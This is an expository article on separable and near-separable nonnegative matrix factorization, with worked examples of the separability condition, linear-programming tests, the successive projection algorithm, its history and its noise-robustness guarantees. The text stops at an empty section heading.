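# Separability and provable algorithms for near-separable nonnegative matrix factorization

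## What does it mean for every component to appear unmixed in the data?

Nonnegative matrix factorization (NMF) approximates a matrix of nonnegative numbers by the product of two smaller nonnegative matrices. Researchers use it to find topics in collections of documents, materials in satellite images and parts in pictures of objects. The data matrix $X$ has $m$ rows and $n$ columns, one column for each document, pixel or picture. The goal is to find a matrix $W$ of size $m \times r$ and a matrix $H$ of size $r \times n$, with $r$ small, such that $X \approx WH$. The $r$ columns of $W$ are the components, and column $j$ of $H$ contains their weights, or amounts, in data column $j$. Because no entries are negative, components can add up but never cancel, so they can be thought of as ingredients in a mixture. Separability is the assumption that each component occurs by itself in at least one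 column of the data.

Take four documents and count three words in each, "goal", "vote" and "year" (one row per word):

$$X = \begin{pmatrix} 8 & 0 & 8 & 16 \\ 0 & 12 & 6 & 6 \\ 2 & 8 & 6 & 8 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 8 & 0 \\ 0 & 6 \\ 2 & 4 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 1 & 2 \\ 0 & 2 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = WH.$$

The first component is a sports topic and the second is a politics topic. The third document contains one unit of each topic, and the fourth contains two units of sports and one of politics. This $X$ is separable because the first document contains only sports and the second contains only politics.

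Vavasis (2007), in *On the complexity of nonnegative matrix factorization*, proved that finding an exact factorization is NP-hard, so no algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time unless P = NP. Later papers often credit him with a proof of NP-completeness, but *A universality theorem for nonnegative matrix factorizations* (2016) points out that he explicitly left that question open. A polynomial-time algorithm for exact factorization exists for each fixed $r$, but Gillis (2017), in *Introduction to Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, knew of no way to use it in practice, even on small matrices. For approximate factorization, Vandaele (2026), in *Strong NP-Hardness of Rank-2 Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, proved that finding the best least-squares fit is already NP-hard with two components. Even when an exact factorization exists, there are usually many others that fit just as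 well.

### The condition, and two ways to picture it

A nonnegative matrix $X$ is separable with $r$ components if $X = WH$, with $W$ and $H$ nonnegative, and $H$ contains an $r \times r$ identity matrix up to scaling and order. In the example, the first two columns of $H$ are $(1,0)$ and $(0,2)$, an identity matrix with its second column doubled. After reordering the data columns and moving the scale factors into $W$, Gillis and Vavasis (2012), in *Fast and Robust Recursive Algorithms for Separable Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, write the condition as

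$$X = W\,[\,I_r,\; H'\,].$$

The first $r$ columns of this product are $W$. So separability means that every component is, up to a positive factor, a column of the data. A data column that contains only one component is called a pure column. Under separability, finding $W$ requires finding only $r$ column indices instead of $m \times r$ unknown numbers. Every matrix is trivially separable with $n$ components, because $X = XI$, so the assumption is meaningful only when $r$ is well below $n$.

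The first picture uses cones. The conical hull of the columns of $W$, written $\text{cone}(W)$, is the set of all their nonnegative combinations. Each data column is a nonnegative combination of the components, so $\text{cone}(X)$ always lies inside $\text{cone}(W)$. If the components are themselves data columns, $\text{cone}(W)$ also lies inside $\text{cone}(X)$, and the two cones are equal. Vu Thanh (2024), in *Low-Rank Matrix Factorizations with Volume-based Constraints and Regularizations*, takes this equality as the meaning of separability. In three dimensions, one can imagine the cone as an infinite pyramid with its tip at the origin. The data columns are arrows inside it, and the pure columns run along its edges. These edges are the cone's extreme rays, the directions that no nonnegative combination of other directions in the cone can produce.

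For the second picture, divide every column by its sum. Remove any zero columns first, and let $D_X$ and $D_W$ be the diagonal matrices that hold the column sums of $X$ and $W$. Then

$$X D_X^{-1} = \left(W D_W^{-1}\right)\left(D_W H D_X^{-1}\right).$$

Write this as $\tilde X = \tilde W \tilde H$. The columns of $\tilde X$ and $\tilde W$ sum to one by construction. The columns of $\tilde H$ then have to do so as well, since for every $j$

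$$1 = \sum_i \tilde x_{ij} = \sum_k \Big(\sum_i \tilde w_{ik}\Big)\tilde h_{kj} = \sum_k \tilde h_{kj}.$$

The weights are now proportions, and each data column lies in the convex hull of the components, the set of combinations whose nonnegative weights sum to one. The division moves every column onto the slice of the cone where the coordinates sum to one, and each edge of the cone becomes a corner, or vertex, of that slice. In the example, the two topics become $(0.8, 0, 0.2)$ and $(0, 0.6, 0.4)$. The third document becomes $(0.4, 0.3, 0.3)$, halfway between them, and the fourth is a third of the way from sport to politics.

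When the data are noisy, normalisation magnifies the errors in columns with small sums, such as those for very short documents or very dark pixels, because it divides them by a small number. *Anchor-Free Correlated Topic Modeling* (2016) warns that on real data this step may amplify noise and spoil the conditioning achieved by earlier processing. Gillis and Vavasis prefer a looser condition in which the weights of a column sum to at most one, which allows for shadows and pixels with no signal. Their analysis requires nonnegative weights but allows negative entries in $W$, and therefore in the data, provided the columns of $W$ are linearly independent.

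### One linear program per column

The geometry turns the factorization problem into a yes-or-no question about each column: is $x_j$ a nonnegative combination of the other columns? That is, do numbers $c_i \ge 0$ exist such that

$$x_j = \sum_{i \neq j} c_i x_i\,?$$

This is a linear program, meaning that its equations and inequalities are linear in the unknowns, so standard methods solve it in polynomial time. It has $n-1$ unknowns and $m$ equations. If a solution exists, $x_j$ is a mixture and one can set it aside; otherwise, $x_j$ lies on an extreme ray and belongs in $W$.

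In the word-count example, the third document is a mixture because it equals the first document plus half the second. The first document is pure. It has a zero in the row for "vote", where the other three have 12, 6 and 6, so writing it as a combination of them would require every $c_i$ to be zero, and that combination could not produce its 8 occurrences of "goal". The same argument, applied to the row for "goal", shows that the second document is pure.

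Arora, Ge and colleagues (2011) proved in *Computing a Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* that this test keeps exactly the right columns. They first normalise and then drop redundant components, those that are mixtures of the other components, which never destroys separability. A mixed column fails the test because the data contain all its ingredients as separate columns. Now suppose a pure column $w_k$ were a combination of data columns different from itself. Each of those columns has a weight below one on component $k$, so their combination is $t\,w_k$, with $t < 1$, plus a remainder made of other components. Subtracting $t\,w_k$ from both sides and dividing by $1-t$ gives $w_k$ as a mixture of the other components, which contradicts the removal of redundant ones.

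If the data contain the same pure column twice, each copy is a combination of the other, so a test that simply discards combinations would throw out both. Arora and colleagues therefore ignore exact copies of the column being tested, and they call a column that survives a "loner".

Once $W$ is known, solving one more small convex problem per column gives the weights. The total running time is polynomial in $m$, $n$ and $r$, whereas trying every set of $r$ columns would take on the order of $n^r$ attempts. Arora and colleagues believed this was the first polynomial-time algorithm for NMF that provably works under a nontrivial condition on the input. They also gave a version that tolerates noise.

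### What is unique

It is easy to read too much into this result. *A Provably Correct and Robust Algorithm for Convolutive Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2019), for instance, credits Arora and colleagues with a proof that the separable model is unique. That is true of the model, in the following sense. Among all factorizations of $X$ whose components are data columns, and which have no redundant component, $W$ is unique up to order and scale. The reason is the equality of cones: any such $W$ generates exactly $\text{cone}(X)$, and a cone in the nonnegative orthant (the region where all coordinates are nonnegative) has only one set of extreme rays. But factorizations with components from outside the data may fit equally well. Consider

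$$X = \begin{pmatrix} 0.75 & 0.25 \\ 0.25 & 0.75 \end{pmatrix} = X \cdot I = I \cdot X.$$

In the first factorization, $W = X$ and $H = I$, so both data columns are pure and the components are two 75/25 blends. In the second, $W = I$ and $H = X$, so the components are the unit vectors $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, neither of which occurs in the data, and both data columns are mixtures. These are the two ends of a continuum, since the components $(a, 1-a)$ and $(1-a, a)$ reproduce $X$ with nonnegative weights for any $a$ from 0.75 to 1. At $a = 0.9$, for example, the first column is 81.25 percent of the first component and 18.75 percent of the second. An algorithm for separable NMF returns $a = 0.75$ because the separability assumption rules out the other values, even though they fit $X$ equally well.

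The number of extreme columns can exceed the nonnegative rank, which is the smallest $r$ that permits an exact factorization. In a small example, Vavasis takes four points in the unit square, at $(0, \tfrac12)$, $(1, \tfrac12)$, $(\tfrac12, \tfrac14)$ and $(\tfrac12, \tfrac34)$, and turns each point $(x,y)$ into the data column $(x, 1-x, y, 1-y)$. An exact factorization with three components corresponds to a triangle that fits inside the square and covers all four points. Vavasis showed that exactly two such triangles exist, one with corners $(0,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,\tfrac12)$, and the other its mirror image. Each has only one corner among the data, so neither factorization is separable. The linear programs would report four pure columns, because each of the four points is a corner of the rhombus they form. The resulting separable factorization, $W = X$, is exact but uses four components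 when three are enough. Arora and colleagues warn against treating the number of extreme columns as equal to the nonnegative rank, a mistake they report in many published proofs.

The rhombus also shows that the weights may not be unique even when $W$ is fixed. A fifth point at its centre is half the sum of the left and right points, and also half the sum of the upper and lower ones. The same can happen whenever the normalised components are linearly dependent. Arora and colleagues note that some possible document is then a mixture of one set of topics and also of an entirely different set. If the components are linearly independent, $W$ determines $H$.

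### Pure columns and pure rows

The literature uses "separability" for two conditions that differ by a transposition, and either can hold without the other. Gillis and Vavasis describe both for text. If $X$ is separable, every topic has a document about only that topic. If the transpose of $X$ is separable, every topic has a word that appears only in that topic. The first condition requires pure columns of $X$ and puts the identity matrix in $H$, while the second requires pure rows and puts it in $W$.

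Topic modellers call the pure words anchor words. *Sparse topic modeling via spectral decomposition and thresholding* (2023) defines a word as an anchor for a topic if its row of the word-by-topic matrix has a single nonzero entry, in that topic's column. In hyperspectral imaging, where each pixel records reflected light at many wavelengths, the pure-pixel assumption is that for every material, some pixel shows that material alone. Specialists used this assumption in the 1990s, before anyone called it separability.

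That name comes from Donoho and Stodden, who asked when an NMF recovers the true parts of the objects in a library of images in their 2003 paper *When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?* Their separability rule requires each part, in each of its positions, to have a pixel that is lit only for that part in that position. With one image per column of $X$, a pixel is a row, so this is the pure-row condition. Their test library, Swimmer, has pure rows but no pure columns. It consists of 256 drawings of a figure with four limbs, each in one of four positions, which makes 16 components. Every component has pixels of its own, but no drawing contains only one component because all four limbs are always present.

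Donoho and Stodden proved that the factorization is unique under conditions that included separability and a library containing every combination of parts and positions. They gave no algorithm with a guarantee. In their experiment, existing NMF code run on Swimmer recovered the 16 limb positions but left ghosts of the motionless torso in several of them. Eight years later, Arora and colleagues kept separability (again as pure rows), dropped the second condition, and gave a polynomial-time algorithm, but their conditions do not guarantee uniqueness among all factorizations. *Learning Topic Models* (2012) then applied the method to text, where anchor words make the factorization recoverable because the rows of the data at those words are the rows of $H$, up to scale.

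In any exact factorization, $\text{cone}(W)$ contains the data and lies inside the nonnegative orthant. Pure columns select the smallest such cone, the cone of the data, which gives $W = X$ in the $2 \times 2$ example. Pure rows select the largest. If $W$ contains a scaled identity matrix among its rows, then $Wv$ can be nonnegative only if $v$ is, so $\text{cone}(W)$ is the entire intersection of the orthant with the column space of $W$. In the example this gives $W = I$. Assuming pure documents therefore gives different topics from assuming pure words, although both fit the table exactly. When both conditions hold for the same factorization, the smallest and largest cones coincide, and the factorization with $r$ components is unique up to scaling and reordering of the components. Both conditions hold in the word-count example, where "goal" and "vote" are the anchors.

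Uniqueness does not require full separability of both factors. *On Identifiability of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2017) describes a weaker requirement, the sufficiently scattered condition. Under separability, the columns of $H$ generate the whole nonnegative orthant. Under the weaker condition, they essentially have to cover only a round cone inside the orthant that touches each of its faces. If both factors satisfy this condition, the factorization is unique. However, both factors then need a fair number of zeros, and Vu Thanh observes that $W$ often has too few, for instance in hyperspectral images. In many applications, the uniqueness of $W$ therefore depends on assuming that pure columns exist. *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics* (2018), a survey, describes the risk that they do not exist as sometimes considerable. *Testing Hypotheses of Covariate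 Effects on Topics of Discourse* (2025) imposes anchor words as a constraint that makes the topics well defined, without claiming that anchor words really exist.

### Noise and conditioning

Real measurements never satisfy $X = WH$ exactly. The near-separable model is

$$X = WH + N,$$

where $WH$ is separable and $N$ is a small perturbation. The noise level $\varepsilon$ is the largest norm of any column of $N$. Which norm matters: Gillis and Vavasis measure columns by Euclidean length, while Arora and colleagues use the sum of absolute values, so the two values of $\varepsilon$ are not directly comparable. The noise term can also absorb slight impurity. If the best available column for component $k$ is $(1-\delta)w_k + \delta v$, with $v$ a mixture of other components, one may treat it as pure with an error of length $\delta\,\|v - w_k\|$. A document that is 98 percent sport can stand in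 for a pure one, at a price in $\varepsilon$.

How much noise is too much depends on how different the components are. Two numbers from Gillis and Vavasis enter here. $K(W)$ is the Euclidean length of the longest column of $W$. $\sigma_r(W)$ is the smallest singular value of $W$, which equals the shortest length that $Wu$ can have when $u$ has length one; it is zero exactly when the components are linearly dependent. Their ratio measures the conditioning:

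$$\mathcal{K}(W) = \frac{K(W)}{\sigma_r(W)}.$$

It is at least 1, and it equals 1 when the components are orthogonal and have the same length. It is within a factor $\sqrt{r}$ of the usual condition number, the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value.

The two components $(a, 1-a)$ and $(1-a, a)$ from above, with $a$ between 0.5 and 1, make the behaviour visible. Here $K(W) = \sqrt{a^2 + (1-a)^2}$ and $\sigma_2(W) = 2a - 1$:

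| $a$ | $K(W)$ | $\sigma_2(W)$ | $\mathcal{K}(W)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.1 | 7.1 |
| 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.02 | 35 |

The distance between the two components is $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma_2(W)$. At $a = 0.75$, noise would have to move each pure column by about 0.35 before the two could coincide. At $a = 0.51$, a shift of 0.014 is enough, and once they coincide, no algorithm could detect from the noisy columns that there were two components. Unequal lengths have a similar effect even when the columns are orthogonal. For example, the columns $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 0.1)$ give $\mathcal{K}(W) = 10$, and noise of length 0.1 can erase the shorter one.

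## How does successive projection find the unmixed columns?

Testing every column with a linear program means solving $n$ programs with $n-1$ unknowns each. A hyperspectral image can have a million pixels, and Gillis and Vavasis consider linear programming on that scale impractical. The successive projection algorithm (SPA) uses only lengths and projections, and its running time grows in proportion to $n$. It is a greedy method that picks one column at a time and never revises a choice.

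### The steps

The input is the data matrix $X$ and the number of components $r$.

1. Start with a working copy of the data, $R = X$, and an empty list of indices.
2. Find the column of $R$ with the largest Euclidean length. Call it $u$ and add its index to the list.
3. Project every column $r_j$ of $R$ onto the orthogonal complement of $u$, the set of vectors at right angles to $u$:
$$r_j \;\leftarrow\; r_j - \frac{u^\top r_j}{\|u\|_2^2}\,u.$$
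4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the list contains $r$ indices.

The working copy $R$ is called the residual. The projection turns $u$ into zero, so the algorithm cannot pick it again. The algorithm returns the original columns of $X$ at the listed positions, not the shortened ones in $R$. If two columns tie in step 2, Gillis and Vavasis take the one that was longer in the original data. If $r is unknown, the algorithm can stop when the longest remaining column falls below a threshold. Going from ten components to eleven takes one more round, because the first ten choices stay the same.

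Consider the components $w_1 = (4, 0)$ and $w_2 = (1, 2)$, and let the data contain both of them and their midpoint.

| | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Column | (4, 0) | (1, 2) | (2.5, 1) |
| Length | 4 | 2.24 | 2.69 |
| After projection | (0, 0) | (0, 2) | (0, 1) |
| Length after projection | 0 | 2 | 1 |

SPA picks $w_1$ first. Much of the midpoint's length comes from its share of $w_1$, which the projection then removes. The projected midpoint is exactly half the projected $w_2$, so SPA picks $w_2$ second. A method that took the two longest original columns would return the midpoint, which is a mixture, because it is longer than $w_2$ before the projection.

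### Why the longest column is pure

Gillis and Vavasis prove that, without noise, successive projection always finds the unmixed columns if $X = W[I_r, H']$, where $W$ has rank $r$ and each column of $H'$ has nonnegative entries that sum to at most one.

The first half of the proof shows that no mixture can be as long as the longest component. Take a data column $x = \sum_i h_i w_i$. If its weights sum to less than one, assign the leftover weight $h_0 = 1 - \sum_i h_i$ to the zero vector, $w_0 = 0$. Expanding the squares gives

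$$\|x\|_2^2 \;=\; \sum_{i=0}^{r} h_i \|w_i\|_2^2 \;-\; \sum_{0 \le i < j \le r} h_i h_j \|w_i - w_j\|_2^2.$$

The first sum is a weighted average of squared lengths, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. The second sum is positive whenever two different vectors have positive weight. A mixed column is therefore strictly shorter than its longest component. The same is true of a scaled-down copy of a pure column, which is a weighted average of that column and the zero vector. For the midpoint above, the average is $(16 + 5)/2 = 10.5$ and the second sum is $13/4 = 3.25$. The squared length is the difference, $7.25$, so the midpoint has length about 2.69.

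The second half shows that a projection leaves the problem in the same form. Let $P$ be the matrix that carries out the projection in step 3. The new residual is

$$PX = P(WH) = (PW)H.$$

The projection does not change the weights $H$, so pure columns stay pure and mixed columns stay mixed in the same proportions. In $PW$, the column of the component just found is zero. The other $r-1$ columns are still linearly independent. If a nontrivial combination of them were zero, the same combination of the original components would be a multiple of the component just found, which is impossible because $W$ has rank $r$. The first half of the proof therefore applies to the remaining components, and the longest column of the residual is again pure. By induction, SPA finds a new component in each of the $r$ rounds, after which the residual is zero.

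With three components, all the data lie in a tetrahedron whose corners are the origin and the three components. The first projection flattens the tetrahedron to a triangle, the second flattens the triangle to a line segment, and the third leaves a point. In each round, the point farthest from the origin is a corner.

SPA needs no special rule for repeated pure columns, unlike the linear-program test, because all exact copies of $u$ become zero in the same projection. It also works when the residual contains negative numbers, as it usually does after the first round. But if the columns of $W$ are linearly dependent, so that $W$ has rank $k < r$, the residual becomes zero after $k$ rounds and SPA cannot find the other components.

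### Why the weights must not sum to more than one

Now add a fourth column to the example, three times the midpoint, $(7.5, 3)$. It has the same composition as the midpoint, but its weights sum to three. Its length is 8.08, about twice that of $w_1$, so SPA picks it first. Projecting the other columns shrinks the midpoint to zero and leaves $w_1$ and $w_2$ with exactly the same length, $8/\sqrt{29} \approx 1.49$. The tie rule selects $w_1$, which was longer in the original data. SPA thus returns a mixture and one true component. The missing component satisfies

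$$w_2 = \tfrac{2}{3}\,(7.5, 3) - (4, 0),$$

which needs a negative weight, so the two selected columns do not give a nonnegative factorization of the data.

Dividing each column by its sum fixes this. The midpoint and its triple both become $(0.71, 0.29)$, with length 0.77. The column $w_1$ becomes $(1, 0)$, with length 1, and $w_2$ becomes $(0.33, 0.67)$, with length 0.75. SPA picks $w_1$ first because it is the longest. Projecting out $w_1$ leaves only the second coordinate, which is 0.67 for $w_2$ and 0.29 for the midpoint and its triple, so SPA picks $w_2$ next.

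The same happens with the four documents in the earlier counts of "goal", "vote" and "year". The fourth document, a mixture, has the longest column of raw counts, so SPA would pick it first. After normalisation, SPA picks the sports document and then the politics document.

*Successive Projection Algorithm Robust to Outliers* (2019) recommends this division by the 1-norm, the sum of absolute values, whenever the data do not already meet the condition on the weights. Dividing by the Euclidean length instead would make the algorithm fail, because every column would have length one and all of them would tie for the first selection. Division by the 1-norm turns the weights into proportions only when the data and components are nonnegative. With negative entries, the 1-norm of a mixture no longer equals the weighted sum of its components' 1-norms, so the weights must sum to at most one from the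 start.

### Other ways to choose the column

Step 2 does not have to use Euclidean length. Gillis and Vavasis prove their result for a family of functions $f$ that are zero at the origin, positive elsewhere and strongly convex. To define this, mix two vectors $x$ and $y$ in the proportions $t$ and $1-t$, and let $g(t)$ be the amount by which the weighted average of $f(x)$ and $f(y)$ exceeds the value of $f$ at the mixture. The function is strongly convex with parameter $\mu > 0$ if, for all $x$, $y$ and every $t$ between 0 and 1,

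$$g(t) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mu\, t(1-t)\,\|x-y\|_2^2.$$

Ordinary convexity requires only $g(t) \ge 0$, which ensures that no mixture has a larger value than all its components but allows a mixture to tie with the largest. The positive bound on $g(t)$ rules out these ties.

Two small separable matrices from Gillis and Vavasis show what goes wrong with norms that are only convex:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 1 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

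In both matrices, the third column is the midpoint of the first two. All three columns of the left matrix have a 1-norm of 1, so an algorithm that selects by the 1-norm may start with the mixture. All three columns of the right matrix have a largest entry of 1, so the same can happen with the maximum norm. The unit balls of these two norms have flat sides, and when two components lie on the same flat side, everything between them does too. The Euclidean ball has no flat sides, so the Euclidean norm avoids this problem. Dividing the columns of a nonnegative matrix by their sums gives every nonzero column a 1-norm of exactly 1, which makes the first choice by the 1-norm arbitrary.

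The unit balls of the $p$-norms, $\left(\sum_i |x_i|^p\right)^{1/p}$, have no flat sides when $1 < p < \infty$, so all of these norms are safe without noise. An earlier hyperspectral method, TRI-P, selected pixels by such norms, but its paper reports experiments only with $p = 2$ and does not explain the choice. Gillis and Vavasis give a reason for it. Their error bound under noise grows with the ratio $L/\mu$, where $L$ limits how fast the gradient of $f$ can change. This ratio is at least 1. For every nonzero $x$, $f(x)/\|x\|_2^2$ lies between $\mu/2$ and $L/2$, so if $L = \mu$, $f$ is a multiple of the squared Euclidean length.

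This makes $p = 2$ the best choice for the bound, though not for every matrix. In a small example with a perturbation of size $\epsilon$, Gillis and Vavasis found that successive projection with squared Euclidean length recovers the right columns up to $\epsilon = 0.69$. The limit is 0.31 with $p = 4$, 0.96 with $p = 1.5$, and 1.15 with the function $\sum_i x_i^2/(1+|x_i|)$, which gives less influence to large entries. They left open how to choose $f$ for a given data set.

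Vertex component analysis (VCA), a widely used hyperspectral method, is close to SPA but selects the column that maximises a random linear function $c^\top x$. A linear function on a polytope also reaches its maximum at a vertex, so without noise VCA finds pure columns with probability one. But noise can push a mixed column slightly outside the convex hull of the components, and VCA then selects that column for some directions $c$, however small the push. The result can also change from one run to the next.

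### What it costs

In each round, a direct implementation needs about $2mn$ arithmetic operations to compute the squared lengths, $2mn$ to compute all the products $u^\top r_j$, and $2mn$ to subtract the projections. The total over $r$ rounds is about $6mnr$.

Most of that work is avoidable, because SPA needs the residual only for its column lengths. If $u$ has length one, Pythagoras' theorem gives the squared length of any vector $v$ after projection:

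$$\|(I - uu^\top)v\|_2^2 = \|v\|_2^2 - (u^\top v)^2.$$

The algorithm only needs to store one squared length per column and subtract $(u^\top x_j)^2$ from it in each round, where $u$ is the new direction. In the first example, the squared lengths start at 16, 5 and 7.25. The direction of $w_1$ is $(1, 0)$, so the algorithm subtracts the squares of the first coordinates, 16, 1 and 6.25, which leaves 0, 4 and 1. Later rounds can also use the original columns $x_j$, since each new direction $u$ is at right angles to the earlier ones. The algorithm has to explicitly project only the newly selected column. This reduces the total to about $2mnr$ operations plus a term of order $mr^2$. *Smoothed Separable Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2021) presents SPA in this form from the start.

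The formula is numerically unstable when a column is almost parallel to $u$, because it then subtracts two nearly equal numbers. But such a column has almost no length left after the projection, so the algorithm does not select it. Gillis and Vavasis ran both versions on all their test data, including 40,000 random matrices, and always got the same columns. On a real hyperspectral image with 188 wavelengths and 47,750 pixels, the faster version extracted 15 columns in less than half a second on a laptop. It was about 20 times faster than the direct version, a much larger gain than expected from the operation count alone.

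The gain is even greater for sparse data, which consist mostly of zeros. Subtracting multiples of $u$ replaces zeros with nonzero numbers, so the residual soon has few zeros left. For the 20 Newsgroups text collection, a 19,949 by 43,586 matrix, a full residual would have about 870 million entries and take up roughly 7 gigabytes in double precision. The norm-update version never forms the residual, and Gillis and Vavasis used it to extract 20 columns from this matrix in about half a second. Barbarino and Gillis (2024) therefore advise against implementing SPA as the textbook steps describe it in *On the Robustness of the Successive Projection Algorithm*. They give the operation count as order $r$ times the number of nonzero entries in $X$, essentially one matrix-vector product per component.

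### Pivoted QR and later rediscoveries

Numerical analysts knew this algorithm long before anyone applied it to separable matrices. A QR factorization writes a matrix as the product of a matrix $Q$ with orthonormal columns and an upper triangular matrix $R$ (not the residual above). Businger and Golub (1965), in *Linear Least Squares Solutions by Householder Transformations*, published a program that computes this factorization to solve least-squares problems. In each round it moves the column with the largest remaining sum of squares to the front, a rule known as column pivoting. Their program doesn't project the data as SPA does, but reflects it so that the chosen column lies along a coordinate axis, and then ignores that axis. The remaining coordinates of each column have the same length as its SPA residual, so apart from ties both procedures choose the same columns in the same order.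 The 1965 code also contains the norm-update formula, in a line that subtracts the square of one entry from each stored sum. *The Why and How of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2014) relates SPA to another pivoted QR method, the modified Gram–Schmidt algorithm with column pivoting. Pivoted QR is now a standard library routine, which Netlib documents as xGEQP3, and its first $r$ pivots are the output of SPA.

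The successive projections algorithm (SPA) got its name in chemistry. In *The successive projections algorithm for variable selection in spectroscopic multicomponent analysis*, Araujo and colleagues (2001) predicted the concentrations of five metals from the light that a solution absorbs. Neighbouring wavelengths carry almost the same information, which makes regression unstable, so they used projections to select wavelengths whose information overlaps as little as possible. The columns of their matrix were wavelengths, and they did not assume that any of them was pure. SPA had a prediction error of 0.02 milligrams per litre on the test samples. A genetic algorithm had an error between 0.01 and 0.03, depending on the run, and took 200 times longer.

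Galvão, Araújo and colleagues explain in *Cross-validation for the selection of spectral variables using the successive projections algorithm* that the chemical version of SPA builds a chain of columns from every possible starting column, compares subsets of these chains by how well they predict, and then discards variables that contribute little. They also point out that Matlab's `qr` function can do the projections and by default starts from the longest column. SPA for separable NMF uses only the chain that starts from the longest column.

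*Automatic Spectral Target Recognition in Hyperspectral Imagery* (Ren and Chang, 2003) uses the same projections to find small objects in aerial images. Its automatic target generation process (ATGP) repeatedly takes the pixel with the greatest length after projection. If the user is looking for a known object, ATGP uses that object's spectrum as the first target, and the sequence can differ from SPA's. Otherwise, ATGP starts from the longest pixel and is identical to SPA except for its stopping rule. Ren and Chang caution that this first pixel may be background or interference that doesn't interest the user. Another version, successive volume maximisation (SVMAX), reduces the dimension of the data and then makes the same greedy choices, which aim to select columns that span a large volume.

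In 2012, Gillis and Vavasis analyzed these methods together and gave the first proof that they tolerate noise. They present the proof as the justification missing from the 2001 paper, which had described SPA as more robust than genetic algorithms. But that paper's abstract refers to robustness to the choice of validation samples, not to noise in a separable matrix.

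## How much noise can successive projection tolerate?

Without noise, SPA works because a mixed column is strictly shorter than the longest of its components. Noise can lengthen the mixture and shorten the pure column until their order reverses. Gillis and Vavasis proved a limit on the damage. Their theorem covers $X = WH + N$ with $r \ge 2$, under the same conditions on $W$ and $H$ as without noise. For selection by Euclidean length, the noise level must satisfy

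$$\varepsilon \;<\; \sigma_r(W)\,\min\!\left(\frac{1}{2\sqrt{r-1}},\,\frac14\right)\left(1 + 80\,\frac{K(W)^2}{\sigma_r(W)^2}\right)^{-1}.$$

SPA then returns $r$ data columns, each of which lies close to a different component. The distance is at most

$$\bar\varepsilon \;=\; \varepsilon\left(1 + 80\,\frac{K(W)^2}{\sigma_r(W)^2}\right).$$

For other selection functions, the theorem multiplies the 80 by the ratio $L/\mu$ from the previous section and tightens the limit on the noise accordingly. With $K(W) = 1$, the formulas give these values:

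| $\sigma_r(W)$ | Error per unit of noise | Noise limit, $r = 5$ | Error at that limit, $r = 5$ | Noise limit, $r = 50$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 0.0031 | 0.25 | 0.00088 |
| 0.5 | 321 | 0.00039 | 0.125 | 0.00011 |
| 0.1 | 8,001 | 0.0000031 | 0.025 | 0.0000009 |

For fixed $K(W)$, the admissible noise shrinks roughly with the cube of $\sigma_r$, so it falls by a factor of about 125 when $\sigma_r$ falls from 0.5 to 0.1. The error in the last row is small only because the theorem allows so little noise there. At the largest admissible noise, the error is at most $\sigma_r/4$. Any two components are at least $\sqrt2\,\sigma_r$ apart, so each selected column can be matched unambiguously to one component.

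### Why the guarantee holds

The proof first bounds how much length a column loses by being a mixture. Let $\omega$ be the length of the shortest component or $1/\sqrt2$ times the smallest distance between two components, whichever is less. Consider all mixtures in which no component has a weight above $1-\delta$, with $\delta$ at most one half. Squared length is convex, so it is largest at a corner of this set. Every nonzero corner is $1-\delta$ times one component plus $\delta$ times either another component or the zero vector. By the identity for squared lengths in the previous section, the squared length of such a mixture is at most $K(W)^2 - 2\delta(1-\delta)\omega^2$. Gillis and Vavasis use only half of this gap, $\delta(1-\delta)\omega^2$, which leaves room for remnants of earlier components in later rounds.

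Noise eats into the gap from both sides. Writing $K$ for $K(W)$, it can add at most $2\varepsilon K + \varepsilon^2 \le 3\varepsilon K$ to the squared length of the mixture, and it can take at most $2\varepsilon K$ from the longest pure column. The mixture therefore cannot win if

$$\delta(1-\delta)\,\omega^2 \;\ge\; 5\varepsilon K.$$

Since $1-\delta$ is at least one half, $\delta = 10\varepsilon K/\omega^2$ is large enough. The selected column must then contain at least $1-\delta$ of a single component. The rest of its weight, at most $\delta$, belongs to vectors no more than $2K$ away from that component, so the column's distance from the component is at most

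$$\varepsilon + 2K\delta \;=\; \varepsilon\left(1 + 20\,\frac{K^2}{\omega^2}\right).$$

One factor of $K$ comes from the effect of noise on squared lengths, and the other from the conversion of weights into distances.

It remains to show that the next round starts from a similar position. SPA projects out the noisy column it selected, not the true component $w_p$, so a remnant of $w_p$ survives in the residual. The remnant is no longer than the distance between $w_p$ and the selected column, which is at most $\bar\varepsilon$. The projection cannot lengthen any column of the noise, and it leaves the weights $H$ unchanged. The remaining danger is that it pushes the other components together or shrinks them. A standard result on singular values, the Cauchy interlacing theorem, limits this. After $k$ rounds, the smallest singular value of the $r-k$ remaining components is at least

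$$\sigma_r(W) - \sqrt{k}\,\bar\varepsilon.$$

The condition $\bar\varepsilon \le \sigma_r/(2\sqrt{r-1})$ keeps this above $\sigma_r/2$, which explains the square root in the theorem. The other condition, $\bar\varepsilon < \sigma_r/4$, keeps every remaining component more than twice as long as any remnant. The value of $\omega$ is at least the smallest singular value of the components it describes. Replacing $\omega$ by $\sigma_r/2$ changes the constant from 20 to 80.

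Errors do not multiply from round to round, because a column that is 95 percent pure in the residual is also 95 percent pure in the original data. If $K = 1$, $\sigma_r = 0.5$, $r = 5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.0003$, then $\delta$ is at most 0.012 in the first round, so the selected column is at least 98.8 percent one component. In later rounds, $\omega$ may be as small as 0.25, which lowers the guarantee to 95.2 percent. The corresponding distance is at most 0.096 in each of these rounds.

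### Worst cases and ordinary noise

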